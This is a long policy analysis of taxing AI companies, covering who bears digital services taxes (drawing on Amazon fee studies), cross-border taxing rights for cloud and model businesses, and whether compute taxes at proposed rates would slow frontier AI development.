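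British officials had expected companies to pass on some of the tax. According to ITPro's *Amazon looks set to dodge UK Digital Services Tax*, HMRC admitted during the tax's first year that other companies selling through Amazon would pay 2% more in fees, while Amazon's own retail sales would not be taxed. This would give Amazon a price advantage over the smaller companies that used its marketplace.

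In France, finance minister Bruno Le Maire promised that the tax would affect "no individual and no service user". But a 2019 report on the bill from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, said it was uncertain how far companies would pass the tax on.

The best-known estimate of who would bear the French digital tax came from the advisory firm Deloitte Taj. CCIA, a technology industry association that opposed the tax, commissioned it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *French Digital Tax Will Be Borne by Consumers, Tax Advisers Say* (2019). Deloitte Taj predicted that consumers would bear 55% of the burden, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the technology companies 5%. The firm estimated the total burden at about €570 million in 2019, almost 50% more than the tax would raise, according to Project DISCO's *French consumers and firms will pay most of French digital tax*.

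Deloitte Taj made this forecast before France had collected any of the tax. The forecast was roughly right about Amazon's response, but it expected Facebook to pass on the cost, whereas Meta says it absorbed the tax until 2026. The forecast therefore shouldn't count as evidence of what happened, and the 5% figure was probably too low for the early years.

### What happened to prices on Amazon

Langenmayr and Muddasani produced the most detailed study of who has actually borne a DST. They first examined the fees Amazon charges other companies to store, pack and deliver their goods, using 14 of its published price lists from December 2017 to February 2022. The lists covered France, Italy, Spain, Britain and Germany. Germany had no DST, so it served as a comparison.

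In their main estimate, a tax of one percentage point raised these fees by 0.5%, so Amazon passed on about half of the tax. But the results varied a lot between countries and methods. Using another method, they estimated that the fees rose by 2.5% in France and 2.4% in Spain, close to the 3% tax. The 1.6% rise in Italy was not statistically significant. In Britain the estimate was 6.8%, more than three times the 2% tax, so something else probably increased Amazon's fees at the same time.

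The revised study, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026), concludes that in most countries Amazon raised its fees by roughly the full amount of the tax. This fits better with Amazon's announcements.

They then examined whether shoppers paid more. They compared prices for identical products sold on Amazon by independent sellers and by Amazon itself. Amazon owes the tax only on independent sellers' fees, so a widening gap between the two prices suggests that sellers were passing it on. These are the estimates from the 2025 version, for a year before and a year after each tax began:

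| Country | Rise in independent sellers' prices relative to Amazon's | Consumer cost per €1 or £1 of tax (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2.2% | 1.08–2.27 |
| Italy | 0.8% | 0.16–1.07 |
| Spain | 2.6% | 1.71–2.71 |
| Britain | 1.7% | 1.32–2.73 |

These price rises are surprisingly large compared with the fees. In Amazon's example, a British seller of a £15 item pays about 11p in digital services fees. A 1.7% increase in that item's price is 21p before VAT, almost twice the fees. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that sellers may have rounded their prices up to figures like £9.99, or that Amazon may also have raised fees the researchers couldn't observe.

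Another explanation is that the comparison picked up changes unrelated to the tax. The British tax took effect in April 2020, early in the pandemic, when independent sellers and Amazon may have had different supply problems. In France, the study treats December 2020 as the start of the tax because that is when France began collecting it in earnest. But Amazon had announced higher French fees starting in October 2019. If it went ahead with them, sellers were already paying more throughout the "before" year.

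The results for French books are another reason for caution. French law limits discounts on new books, so Langenmayr and Muddasani expected sellers to have trouble passing on the tax, and they interpret the results as confirming this. But their figures imply that independent sellers' book prices fell by nearly 4% relative to Amazon's. The tax doesn't explain a fall that large, which exceeds the price rise they attribute to the tax for other products.

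An earlier study found that sellers absorbed more of Amazon's fees. *Incidence of Platform Fees* (Tsai, 2021) compared products affected by two Amazon fee increases with products that were not affected. Shoppers paid about 45% of the increase in sellers' fees, and sellers paid the rest. A digital services tax did not cause these increases, but sellers have little reason to respond differently to a fee increase caused by one.

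I trust the finding that Amazon passed on most of the tax more than any estimate of how sellers and shoppers split it. Amazon still lost something, because American companies lose sales and margin even when customers pay the full tax, as Michel points out in *The Washington Anti-DST Consensus*. Michel opposes DSTs, but the point is sound, and the single-seller example shows how large the loss can be.

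### How the cost would spread through the AI industry

If all AI companies paid the tax, competition between them would lead them to pass more of it on to customers, because each could raise its price knowing that its rivals faced the same cost. The largest developers would have to absorb more of the tax if only they paid it, because customers could switch to an exempt rival.

Customers might not notice the tax, because AI prices are falling. Suppose a developer would have cut its price from $10 to $8 per million tokens. If it passed a 3% tax on to customers in full, it would cut the price to $8.25 instead, and customers would still see a price cut.

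#### Investors

A company that is losing money to win customers may prefer to absorb the whole tax rather than raise prices. In the earlier example of a 5% levy, this would have more than doubled Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and its investors would have borne the cost.

This could last for years, as it did at Meta, which had large profits to draw on. But investors cover losses because they expect higher profits later. Once a lab stopped competing so hard for new customers, it would have more reason to pass the tax on to its customers. A government that studied prices only in the first year could therefore wrongly conclude that customers would never pay the tax.

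Shareholders might also bear a tax before the company pays any of it. If investors expected a permanent levy to reduce future profits, the company's share price would fall as soon as the government announced the levy. People who owned shares then, including many employees, would bear the loss, while later buyers would pay the lower price.

#### Long contracts

A developer can't raise a price fixed by contract unless the contract lets it add new taxes. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from two-year contracts that expire evenly over time, and passes on a 3% tax in full whenever a customer renews. The tax is about $300 million a year. The developer would bear roughly $225 million of it in the first year, $75 million in the second and nothing after that.

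Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Spain, where Langenmayr and Muddasani found that Amazon raised its delivery fees six months after the tax began, when it published its next price list. The wording of an AI tax could also affect who pays, because many business contracts make the customer pay sales taxes but leave the supplier to pay taxes on its own income, and a levy on revenue could count as either.

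Contracts also limit a developer's ability to pass a new tax on to its suppliers. Anthropic, for example, couldn't easily make SpaceX share the cost until the two companies renegotiated their compute deal.

#### Chip makers and cloud providers

When chips are scarce, their owners may bear much of a tax on compute. Suppose the demand elasticity for rented compute is 1 and the supply elasticity is only 0.25, because nobody can build data centres quickly. The pass-through to customers is then 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%, and cloud providers bear the other 80% through lower rental income. Several years later, when companies have built more chip factories and data centres, the supply elasticity might be 4, which would raise the pass-through to 80%.

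These elasticities are invented, but the direction is fairly certain. A tax on compute would initially reduce the unusually high profits that shortages create, and would fall more on AI developers and their customers over time. A tax on AI revenue could have the same effect, but weaker, because developers that sold less AI would need fewer chips.

This argument works best for a tax that covers most of the world's demand. If one small country taxed compute, chip makers could sell elsewhere at the same price, so supply to that country would be very elastic even during a global shortage. Buyers there would bear nearly all of the tax.

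#### Small developers

A small company that builds products on another company's model could bear part of a tax even if the law exempted it. Commenting under Amazon's 2026 notice *Update to digital services fee starting March 20*, one online retailer complained about a similar effect of Britain's digital services tax. The retailer was far too small to owe the tax directly but paid Amazon's fee on every sale.

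Suppose a small company sells a claims-processing program for $100, spends $60 on tokens from Anthropic and has $35 of other costs. If Anthropic passes on a 3% tax in full, the tokens cost $61.86 and the company's profit falls from $5 to $3.14. If the company recovered 45% of the increase from its customers, as the Amazon sellers in Tsai's study did, it would still lose about a fifth of its profit.

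The company may also compete with Anthropic. If the law taxed sales of model access but not finished programs, Anthropic could sell its own claims-processing program without paying the tax, just as Amazon pays no DST on its own retail sales. Taxing Anthropic's finished programs as well would remove this advantage and could even favour the small company, which would bear at most $1.86 on a $100 sale while Anthropic owed $3.

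Equal taxation might not produce equal price rises, however. Eisfeld, Yan and Yu modelled a platform that sells its own goods alongside those of independent sellers. In their model, when costs rise for everyone, the platform raises its prices by less than the independent sellers do. An AI developer with its own applications might also raise its prices by less than the companies that buy its tokens, and take customers from them.

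#### Free users

A revenue tax costs a developer nothing when someone uses a free chatbot without adverts. But under the Casar bill's 2% token calculation, a free user who consumed $5 of tokens a month could add 10 cents a month to the developer's tax. The developer couldn't pass that on through the price of a free service, so it would probably offer fewer free answers or a model that is cheaper to run.

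### What this means for the two purposes

For a small safety levy, it may not matter much who pays. An insurance office that spends $1,000 a month on AI would pay about $1 more a month if a 0.1% levy were passed on in full. Supporters can reasonably argue that people who benefit from AI should contribute to its oversight, much as airline passengers help pay for airport security. But they shouldn't promise that only AI companies will pay.

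The promise is especially weak when a country taxes foreign companies. If Britain extended its DST to Anthropic and OpenAI and they passed on the whole tax, British customers would pay the estimated £69 million a year and the companies' shareholders would pay nothing. Britain would also risk American tariffs.

A government that wants the owners to pay should tax profit or shares. A one-time transfer of shares, as Sanders proposes, doesn't raise an AI company's cost of answering each question, so it gives the company little reason to raise its prices. Existing shareholders would bear nearly all of the cost. But if investors expected more transfers, they would demand a higher return before putting more money into AI, and customers could eventually pay part of that.

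A tax meant to reduce the use of AI works by raising prices for customers. If a developer absorbed the tax, its customers would have no reason to use less, at least while its investors were willing to pay. Faivre and Cen warn that a corrective tax can burden the wrong people if the government chooses the wrong activity or taxpayer. For example, if the danger came mainly from training, a general token tax would make an insurance office pay more to process claims with AI, even though that use endangers nobody.

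## Which country could tax cloud and model businesses

A country can tax only the companies and activities its laws reach, and a single AI service can involve several countries. Suppose Sparrow, an American company, trains a model in Texas. Nimbus, a separate American cloud company, runs the model on its own servers in Ireland and sells access to it. A delivery firm in Kenya pays Nimbus $1 million a year to use the model for planning routes. Nimbus keeps $200,000 and passes $800,000 to Sparrow.

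Under present rules, each government can tax a different part of this business:

| Government | What it can tax now | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Property and equipment at the training site | Income from sales to Kenya |
| United States | The worldwide profits of Sparrow and Nimbus | Sparrow's sales, while it makes a loss |
| Ireland | Nimbus's data centre: its profit, property and electricity | Sparrow's profit |
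| Kenya | The customer's purchase and the seller's Kenyan turnover | Training, the servers and most of the profit |

### Permanent establishment and rented servers

Tax treaties usually let a country tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a permanent establishment there, meaning a fixed place of business such as an office or factory. GGI's *The Next Tax Treaty Battle* (2026) gives the example of a consulting firm that remotely advises a multinational in another country and has no office there. The client's country may have no right to tax the firm's profit, however valuable the advice is.

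Nimbus has a permanent establishment in Ireland because it owns a building there and employs technicians to run it. Sparrow usually has none, even though its model runs entirely in that building. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes a model tax treaty. Under its commentary on the treaty, a server can be a permanent establishment even with no staff, but only if the foreign company has the server at its disposal. Software alone can't be one because it has no physical location. An ordinary cloud customer like Sparrow doesn't have a server at its disposal, because Nimbus chooses which machine handles each request and Sparrow's staff can't walk in and use it.

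The answer is less clear for the large, long contracts that AI developers sign. If Sparrow leased a whole hall of machines for five years and decided how to use them, Ireland could argue that the hall was Sparrow's place of business. Ireland might still collect little, because treaties assign profit largely according to the work people do, and nobody from Sparrow works in the hall. Irish officials might treat the hall as a contractor that earns its running costs plus 5%. If those costs were $20 million, the profit would be $1 million and the tax would be $150,000 at Ireland's 15% rate for large groups, however much Sparrow earned from the answers.

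Kenya has no income tax treaty with the United States, so it has more freedom to tax American companies than a treaty would allow. In December 2024 it replaced its digital services tax with a tax on foreign companies that have a "significant economic presence" in the country. The law treats 10% of a foreign seller's Kenyan turnover as profit and taxes it at 30%, which amounts to 3% of turnover. Nimbus would owe $30,000 on the delivery firm's $1 million, even if Nimbus made no profit. Sparrow would probably owe nothing, because its customer is Nimbus.

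### Who owns the model weights

A company can develop a model in one country and report its profit in another. Before training begins, Sparrow could have a subsidiary in a low-tax country pay part of the development cost in return for the right to use the model outside the United States. Sparrow's American engineers would still do the work, and the weights could stay on the same servers.

Suppose Sparrow later sells $1 billion of access abroad through an Irish sales company with $400 million of costs. The sales company pays a $550 million royalty to the subsidiary that owns the foreign rights, which is in the low-tax country, and reports a profit of only $50 million. Irwin and colleagues describe a similar method in which a subsidiary reduces its taxable profit by paying interest on debt to another company in the group.

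Tax authorities require companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would. That price is hard to check for a frontier model because developers rarely sell the complete rights to one. Sparrow would also gain by transferring the rights early, when nobody yet knew whether the model would succeed.

American tax rules now give Sparrow much less reason to move the rights abroad. Since 2026, the United States has charged American companies about 14% on much of the income they earn abroad from rights held at home, and 12.6% or more, before credits, on the profits of their foreign subsidiaries. On $550 million of profit, moving the rights would save Sparrow about $8 million. But this doesn't help the countries where Sparrow's customers are, which lose the profit whether the royalty goes to a low-tax island or to California.

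### Taxing the purchase where the user is

A country can avoid most of these problems by taxing the purchase instead of the seller's profit. About 170 countries have a value-added tax (VAT), Bloomberg Government notes, and many now require foreign sellers of digital services to charge it. If a student in Nairobi buys a $20 chatbot subscription, Kenya's 16% VAT adds $3.20, even if the seller has no office or server in Kenya.

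Businesses are different because they can normally deduct the VAT they owe on purchases from the VAT they collect from their own customers. If the delivery firm owes $160,000 of VAT on its $1 million purchase, it can deduct the same amount, so Kenya gains no extra revenue from the firm's use of AI as such. Banks and insurers usually can't make the deduction, because most of their own sales are exempt from VAT. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt business use from their token tax, to avoid discouraging investment. This makes economic sense, but it gives up most of the revenue if most AI sales are to businesses.

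Irwin and colleagues favour taxing tokens where people use them because this lets countries without AI companies or large data centres, which they call the "Compute South", share in the revenue. A tax at the data centre would give the money to countries like Ireland that already have the investment.

#### Finding the user

A seller can use billing addresses, bank details and IP addresses to locate consumers for VAT, much as companies do for Britain's digital services tax. The European Union generally asks for two pieces of evidence that agree.

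A business's billing address does not show where its staff use the model. If a bank in London buys 10,000 subscriptions and 500 of the users work in Nairobi, the seller may see only a British customer. Kenya could ask the bank to split the bill among countries in proportion to its staff in each, but Kenyan officials would need the bank's records to check the result.

Resellers also make it harder to tell where the final customer is, because only Nimbus, the reseller, knows that the delivery firm is in Nairobi. The simplest solution is to make the company that bills the final customer collect the tax. If Kenya also charged Sparrow, it would tax most of the same payment twice.

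Software agents make IP addresses much less useful for locating customers. The delivery firm might use an agent that runs on a server in Frankfurt and calls Sparrow's model, then starts a second agent in Singapore to check traffic data. The IP addresses would point to Germany and Singapore, although the firm and its deliveries are in Kenya. Taxing the payment where the agent's customer is, wherever the agent runs, would be better. This works for a local delivery firm, but a multinational whose agents serve offices in 30 countries would still have to divide its bill among those countries.

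### Chicago's cloud tax

Chicago has taxed leased computer time since 1974 and has already had to answer many of these questions. Its lease tax, which also applies to rented cars and tuxedos, covers cloud services because the city treats a customer who uses a provider's computer over the internet as leasing it. The Illinois Policy Institute's *Using Microsoft, Salesforce, ChatGPT will cost more under Johnson's Cloud Tax* (2025), which criticises the tax, lists ChatGPT and Amazon Web Services among the services affected.

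The current rate is 15% for all leases, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chicago Finance Department Announces Tax Changes for January 2026* (2025). It was 11% in 2025, and 5.25% for most cloud services in 2016. Mayor Brandon Johnson wants to raise it to 20% for most leases in 2027, but the city council had not agreed as of late November 2026, according to CBS News' *Mayor Johnson revises 2027 Chicago budget plan* (2026). The council has until the end of December to pass a budget.

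The Chicago Department of Finance's taxpayer guide *Nonpossessory Computer Leases* (2015) explains that the city's tax depends on where the customer uses the service, even if the provider's computer is elsewhere. If that location is unclear, the provider can use the customer's home or main business address, as shown by, for example, a credit card's billing address. For a company with several offices, the city presumes that each employee uses the service at their main office.

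Suppose a company buys cloud subscriptions for 30 workers in Chicago and 10 in the suburbs, at $1,000 each. It owes $4,500 in tax on the $30,000 it spent for the Chicago workers. If the provider doesn't know where the workers are, it can rely on the company's own figures or estimates. Under Chicago's newer tax on social media companies, a consumer is presumed to be in Chicago if their IP address indicates it, according to BDO's *Chicago Introduces Social Media Tax, Increases Personal Property Lease Transaction Rate*.

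The customer legally owes the lease tax, but a provider with enough of a connection to the city has to collect it. Otherwise the customer must pay the city directly, which is a weak point because a small business may not know that it owes anything. The Department of Finance acknowledged in 2015 that many providers and customers had been unaware of the tax, and offered to waive penalties and most past tax if they came forward.

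Chicago doesn't tax a customer who leases something in order to lease the same thing to others. A reseller of model access could use this exemption, so only its final customer would pay. But a company that builds its own program on a model may be leasing out something different, in which case the city could tax both the tokens it buys and the program it leases out.

AI agents could also make it harder to distinguish using a computer from buying a service. Chicago taxes access to a database that a customer searches, but not a payment to a provider for writing a report. If a company charges for a report that an AI agent wrote with no human help, it could claim to be selling an untaxed service. As agents do more tasks from start to finish, more companies would have a reason to sell results instead of access.

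So far, even a 15% tax gives small customers little reason to move. In Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago small business owner says mayor's proposed tax hike could add to* (2026), Joe Angelastri, who runs a newsstand with five employees in Chicago and two in the suburb of Evanston, said he might do some work through Evanston if the city pushed too hard. He had paid $110 in tax on services such as Google Workspace, and a 20% rate would add about $37. A bank with thousands of subscriptions would save much more by moving, but it would have to move its staff as well as its servers.

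### Attempts at a common rule

The OECD's proposal, Pillar One, would have given countries a right to tax some of the profit of the world's largest companies wherever their customers are. The main part, called Amount A, applies to groups with more than €20 billion of revenue and a profit margin above 10%:

profit assigned to a country = 25% × (worldwide profit − 10% of worldwide revenue) × the country's share of sales

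By June 2024 only one jurisdiction objected to adopting the treaty text, according to an OECD report. The deadlines for signing and ratifying it then passed, and the proposal made no progress in 2025, according to the advisory firm A&M Tax. Governments are still discussing the subject but remain far from a treaty. In May 2026 the G7 countries, including the United States, said they expected a "shared understanding" of the problem by the end of the year (Bloomberg Tax, *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End*, 2026). In October, countries in the wider OECD forum asked the organisation to draw up a plan for further work (Pinner, *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*, 2026).

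The United Nations added its own rule, Article 12B, to its 2021 model treaty, according to UN DESA (2024). Two countries can copy the article into a treaty between them. It lets the customer's country tax payments for automated digital services at a rate the two countries agree. The seller can instead choose to pay ordinary profit tax on an assumed local profit:

assumed profit = 30% × profit margin × local revenue

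Suppose Sparrow grew to €40 billion in worldwide revenue, including €200 million from direct sales in Kenya. The table compares what Kenya could collect if Sparrow made a profit or a loss, assuming a 30% tax on profit and an agreed rate of 3% on payments.

| Rule | Tax if Sparrow earns €8 billion | Tax if Sparrow makes a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent establishment, with no office in Kenya | €0 | €0 |
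| Pillar One | €1.5 million | €0 |
| Article 12B, if Sparrow chooses the profit option | €3.6 million | €0 |
| Article 12B, if Sparrow pays on revenue | €6 million | €6 million |
| Kenya's own 3% tax on turnover | €6 million | €6 million |

Sparrow would choose the profit option under Article 12B whenever its margin was below a third. That option, like Britain's low-profit option, would exempt a loss-making lab. Kenya's own tax would collect more than either international rule, so Kenya would need some other benefit from joining an agreement.

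#### The UN's draft protocol

Countries are negotiating a UN tax convention with a separate protocol on cross-border services, which could apply between many countries at once. The first full draft, published in July 2026, defines automated digital services as those that need minimal human involvement from the provider. EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) lists cloud computing among the draft's examples. Access to a model isn't on EY's list but appears to fit the definition. The draft also covers digital services taxes, but not VAT.

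A country could tax a payment for such services if the payer or consumer lives there, the end users are there, or the users' data comes from there, according to *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross border services* (2026) from ICTD, a tax research centre. In the London bank example, Britain could claim the payment because the customer is British, and Kenya could claim part of it because 500 users are in Nairobi. The draft protocol seems to rank these tests, but ICTD doubts that the ranking would prevent overlapping claims. *Nations Concerned By Nexus For Service Fees In UN Tax Pact* (Pinner, 2026) reports that some governments raised the same concern in August.

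The National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC Comments on the Co-Lead's Draft Protocol on the Taxation of Income* (2026), written on behalf of American businesses, adds that many sellers lack the information to apply the tests. It asks for an exemption for small payments and objects that a tax on gross payments would hit companies that make losses.

The draft also has a profit option, based on a "reasonable allocation" of the seller's profit. ICTD warns that a multinational could leave little profit in the company that makes the sale. In the earlier example, Sparrow's Irish sales company had a margin of only 5% after paying its royalty, so Kenya's share would be small. Article 12B can avoid this by using the profit of the whole group. ICTD also says a seller might reduce its tax by placing a few employees in the country, because the draft would then appear to limit taxable profit to what those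 employees earned for the company.

The protocol's tax rates are still blank, as is its rule on existing treaties, which cover more than 80% of cross-border trade in services by value. The protocol would change little if it applied only where no treaty exists, except for low-income countries, since treaties cover only 11% of their service imports.

ICTD thinks the protocol could help countries like Kenya by making the seller's home country give a tax credit for what the seller pays in Kenya. The seller would then have less reason to pass the tax on to Kenyan customers. But according to Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*, the United States left the negotiations in February 2025. It wouldn't have to give Sparrow or Nimbus a credit, and the National Foreign Trade Council says American law generally doesn't allow credits for taxes that aren't income taxes. Kenya could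 still collect its tax from American companies, but the United States might retaliate.

Negotiators of the UN tax convention are meeting in Nairobi until December 10, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. They remain divided over whether the main convention should recognise a country's right to tax companies that have no physical presence there. Indonesia wants to keep wording that recognises this right, while Pakistan complained that the revised text grants no right to tax at all, according to Tax Justice Network's page of running updates, *UN tax convention* (2025). The committee is due to send final texts to the UN General Assembly in September 2027, and countries would then have to ratify them.

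### What could move to avoid a tax

#### Training

Sparrow could train its next model outside Texas, because no customer is waiting for an answer during training. If Texas taxed a $500 million training run at 10% and a site in Oklahoma cost 5% more, Sparrow would save $25 million by moving. Faivre and Cen warn that companies might seek out the lowest taxes, including by moving computation abroad.

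The best evidence that data centres respond to taxes comes from American states that compete for them. In *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), the Virginia legislature's audit commission estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's sales tax exemption for data centres would not have come without it. Usual estimates for business incentives are much lower. Timothy Bartik's 2018 review, *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, concluded that incentives typically change the decisions of 2% to 25% of the companies that receive them.

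Data centres are probably more sensitive to tax than most businesses, because they buy so much equipment and can serve distant customers. A 6% sales tax on $10 billion of servers costs the owner $600 million, and is due again whenever the servers are replaced. But the Virginia figure is an estimate of what companies would have done, not a count of companies that left. It also concerns a choice between states, so much of the lost investment would have gone elsewhere in America. A national tax would probably drive away a smaller share.

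Virginia's new electricity tax should provide better evidence. Faivre and Cen report that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them, which should also help. But power shortages may make it hard to isolate the effect of taxes, because a company that has waited years for a grid connection won't readily give it up to save a few per cent.

Training is hard to move abroad because a large run needs hundreds of megawatts of power and tens of thousands of advanced chips at one site or a few closely connected sites. The United States also requires licences to export many of these chips to China and some other countries. Existing data centres would mostly stay where they are, so a tax would mainly affect where companies build new ones.

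#### Inference

Nimbus could much more easily move the work of answering users out of Ireland. A company can copy a two-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour, then run it in any data centre with suitable chips. Distance matters little for many uses. A signal takes at least 70 milliseconds to travel from Nairobi to Dublin and back, which a user would hardly notice if the model took several seconds to answer.

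An Irish tax on inference could therefore send work to Finland or Spain without changing the service in Kenya. Scarce chips and laws that require some data to stay in a country would slow the move, but Ireland would have little power to raise the price of AI for anyone.

#### Users and open-weight models

Users are the hardest part of a cloud or model business to move. A delivery firm that needs drivers in Kenya can't avoid a tax on Kenyan use by choosing a model that runs in another country. But a multinational could route its purchases through a foreign office, and some consumers would give a false address.

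Open-weight models are a bigger gap, because Kenya would have no seller to tax if the delivery firm ran one on its own computers. If the firm bought a $20,000 machine, Kenya could still charge VAT on the import and the electricity, but the firm could normally deduct that VAT. If it rented a foreign cloud computer instead, Kenya could tax the rent but not the free model. A 3% tax would rarely justify switching, since the firm would have to maintain the system and accept the published model's limits, but a 50% tax often would.

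### Which countries could price training

Kenya can raise money from AI companies, but it can hardly affect what they do in Texas. If Kenyan customers provide 0.5% of Sparrow's revenue, a 3% tax on those sales takes 0.015% of Sparrow's total revenue, even if Sparrow absorbs the whole tax. If Kenya instead charged a $300 million fee based on the compute Sparrow used for training, and Sparrow earned $200 million a year in Kenya, Sparrow would stop selling there and train the model anyway.

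The European Union has more influence because its market is much larger. A lab with $10 billion of European sales might pay the $300 million. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, so regulators would have a starting point for the calculation. But they would still depend on the developer's own records for work done in another country, and the developer could keep its most advanced models out of Europe.

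The United States can tax both training and use. Most of the leading developers are American, and Congress already taxes American companies on profits they earn abroad. It could design a training tax the same way, so that Sparrow would owe it whether it trained a model in Texas or Norway. Congress could also tax purchases by American customers, even though the country has no VAT. China has a large home market and similar powers over its own developers. Neither government could directly tax training that the other's companies did at home.

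## Whether a tax would slow the most capable models

Nobody has yet observed an AI tax slowing a lab. The evidence comes from economic models, which mostly use assumed numbers, and from the closest real event, a training delay that Anthropic chose for itself in November 2026. Both suggest that taxes at the rates politicians have proposed would barely change the pace of frontier development. A tax would probably have to raise the price of compute to several times its current level to delay frontier development by a year.

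### From the price of compute to the pace of research

A tax on compute can slow a lab only if it raises the price the lab pays. When chips are scarce, the owners of data centres may absorb much of the tax. If their customers bear 20% of it, as in the earlier hypothetical example, a 10% tax raises the price the lab pays by 2%.

A lab may not buy less compute even if a tax raises the price. Gan notes that Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before using it, so a new tax would change few purchases in its first year. A lab can also raise money to pay the tax. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That would cover a 100% tax on its compute for about three years at its 2026 rate of spending. Its leaders might think the tax worth paying. According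 to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence partly to show the industry that responsible practices are possible, which gives it a reason beyond profit to keep its models among the most capable.

A lab that buys less compute because of a tax can choose which uses to cut. Suppose it has 100 units and uses 50 for research, and a 25% tax means the same budget buys only 80. If it cuts every use by the same proportion, research falls to 40 units. If it cuts only the compute for customers and free users, research stays at 50 and the tax doesn't slow it. Anthropic might favor research, because Gan infers from the company's registration statement that it already sells less than customers would buy so that it can keep chips for research. But a lab that turns away too many customers will have less money for next year's chips.

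Even when a lab does cut research compute, progress falls less than proportionally. Gan assumes that

pace of progress = productivity of the lab's research model × √(research compute)

Halving research compute therefore multiplies the pace of progress by √0.5, or 0.71, a fall of 29%. Gan also tries exponents from 0.3 to 1 in place of the square root's 0.5, and over that range halving compute slows progress by 19% to 50%.

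Gan's scenario runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The transition takes 18 months at full speed and 22.1 months with half the research compute. This 4.1-month delay would be 7.5 months if compute weren't growing, but a slowed lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Gan takes the growth of compute as given and doesn't model a tax. The table below uses Gan's equation to estimate what a tax on all compute would do, under assumptions that favour the tax: chip owners pass on all of it, labs don't increase their budgets, and labs cut every use of compute equally.

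| Tax on compute | Compute the same budget buys | Pace, relative to no tax | Delay to the 18-month scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% | 0.5 months |
| 25% | 80% | 89% | 1.3 months |
| 100% | 50% | 71% | 4.1 months |
| 300% | 25% | 50% | 8.6 months |
| 550% | 15% | 39% | 12 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) cites Dario Amodei's argument that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining one year would take a compute tax of about 550%, and gaining two would take roughly 3,100%, making compute 32 times as expensive.

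Direct limits would be more reliable than a tax. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses controlling when a country's developers reach a given level of capability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes one of the group's options, which would require labs to reserve at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, a tenth of the share in Gan's scenario. A tax would have to make compute ten times as expensive to cut capability research that far at a lab with a fixed budget, and the lab could undo the cut by raising more money.

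### Proposed taxes and current spending

Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier, according to Gan. That spending grew about 12% a month. The next table applies four taxes to Anthropic's first nine months of 2026, when it had $33 billion of revenue and spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure. The last column shows how long its compute spending would take to grow by the same percentage.

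| Tax | Cost over nine months | Share of compute spending | Equivalent growth in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of revenue | $33 million | 0.2% | Half a day |
| 3% of revenue | $1.0 billion | 5% | Two weeks |
| 10% on compute | $1.9 billion | 10% | 25 days |
| 100% on compute | $18.8 billion | 100% | Six months |

Anthropic was among the fastest-growing labs, so these taxes would be somewhat larger relative to another lab's growth. But the 3% levy would have a mild effect even in a worst case. If research took half of Anthropic's compute and the company cut research by the full $1.0 billion, research compute would fall by about 11% and the pace of progress by 5% or 6%. That would suit people who want a levy to fund safety work and change little else.

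Better chips also offset a percentage tax over time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dollar buys 35% more compute each year. The same budget could then buy as much compute as it did before the tax within four months if the tax were 10%, and in a little over two years if it were 100%. A fixed charge per operation would lose less of its effect as prices fell, so it suits a tax meant to slow scaling, whereas a percentage suits a levy to fund safety.

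### What Anthropic's delay would change

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wrote in an essay that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and said that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

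The delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because other research continues while one training run is delayed. By the earlier estimate, the final training run uses about a tenth of a lab's research and development compute. If that tenth were idle for six weeks, the lab would lose about two days of progress, by Gan's equation. The lab will also have more compute when the delayed run starts. Gan calculates that a lab that began a year late could repeat its original research path using an eighth of its compute instead of half. By the same calculation, a lab that began six weeks late would need about 43% of its compute.

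This rough calculation covers dates but not safety. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is using the pause to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to set up computing systems that protect its model weights from theft. That could make the delay worthwhile even if it hardly slows progress. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests that investors were not alarmed.

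Another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones, may slow AI development more than the six-week training delay. Gould and Bostock put this wait into the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress and found that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The 14-day wait probably has a larger effect than the training delay because it applies to every new model, while the training delay happens once. Even the 60-day wait has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The figures for the wait and the training delay come from different models, so they are only roughly comparable.

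A tax on large pretraining runs could be as easy to work around as the training delay. If the tax made a lab give up the tenth of its research compute that goes to the final run, its progress would slow by only 5%, according to Gan's equation. But the equation treats all research compute as interchangeable, and a lab that could never do a large run would surely slow by more than that. A tax on all research compute would be harder for the lab to avoid by shifting its work.

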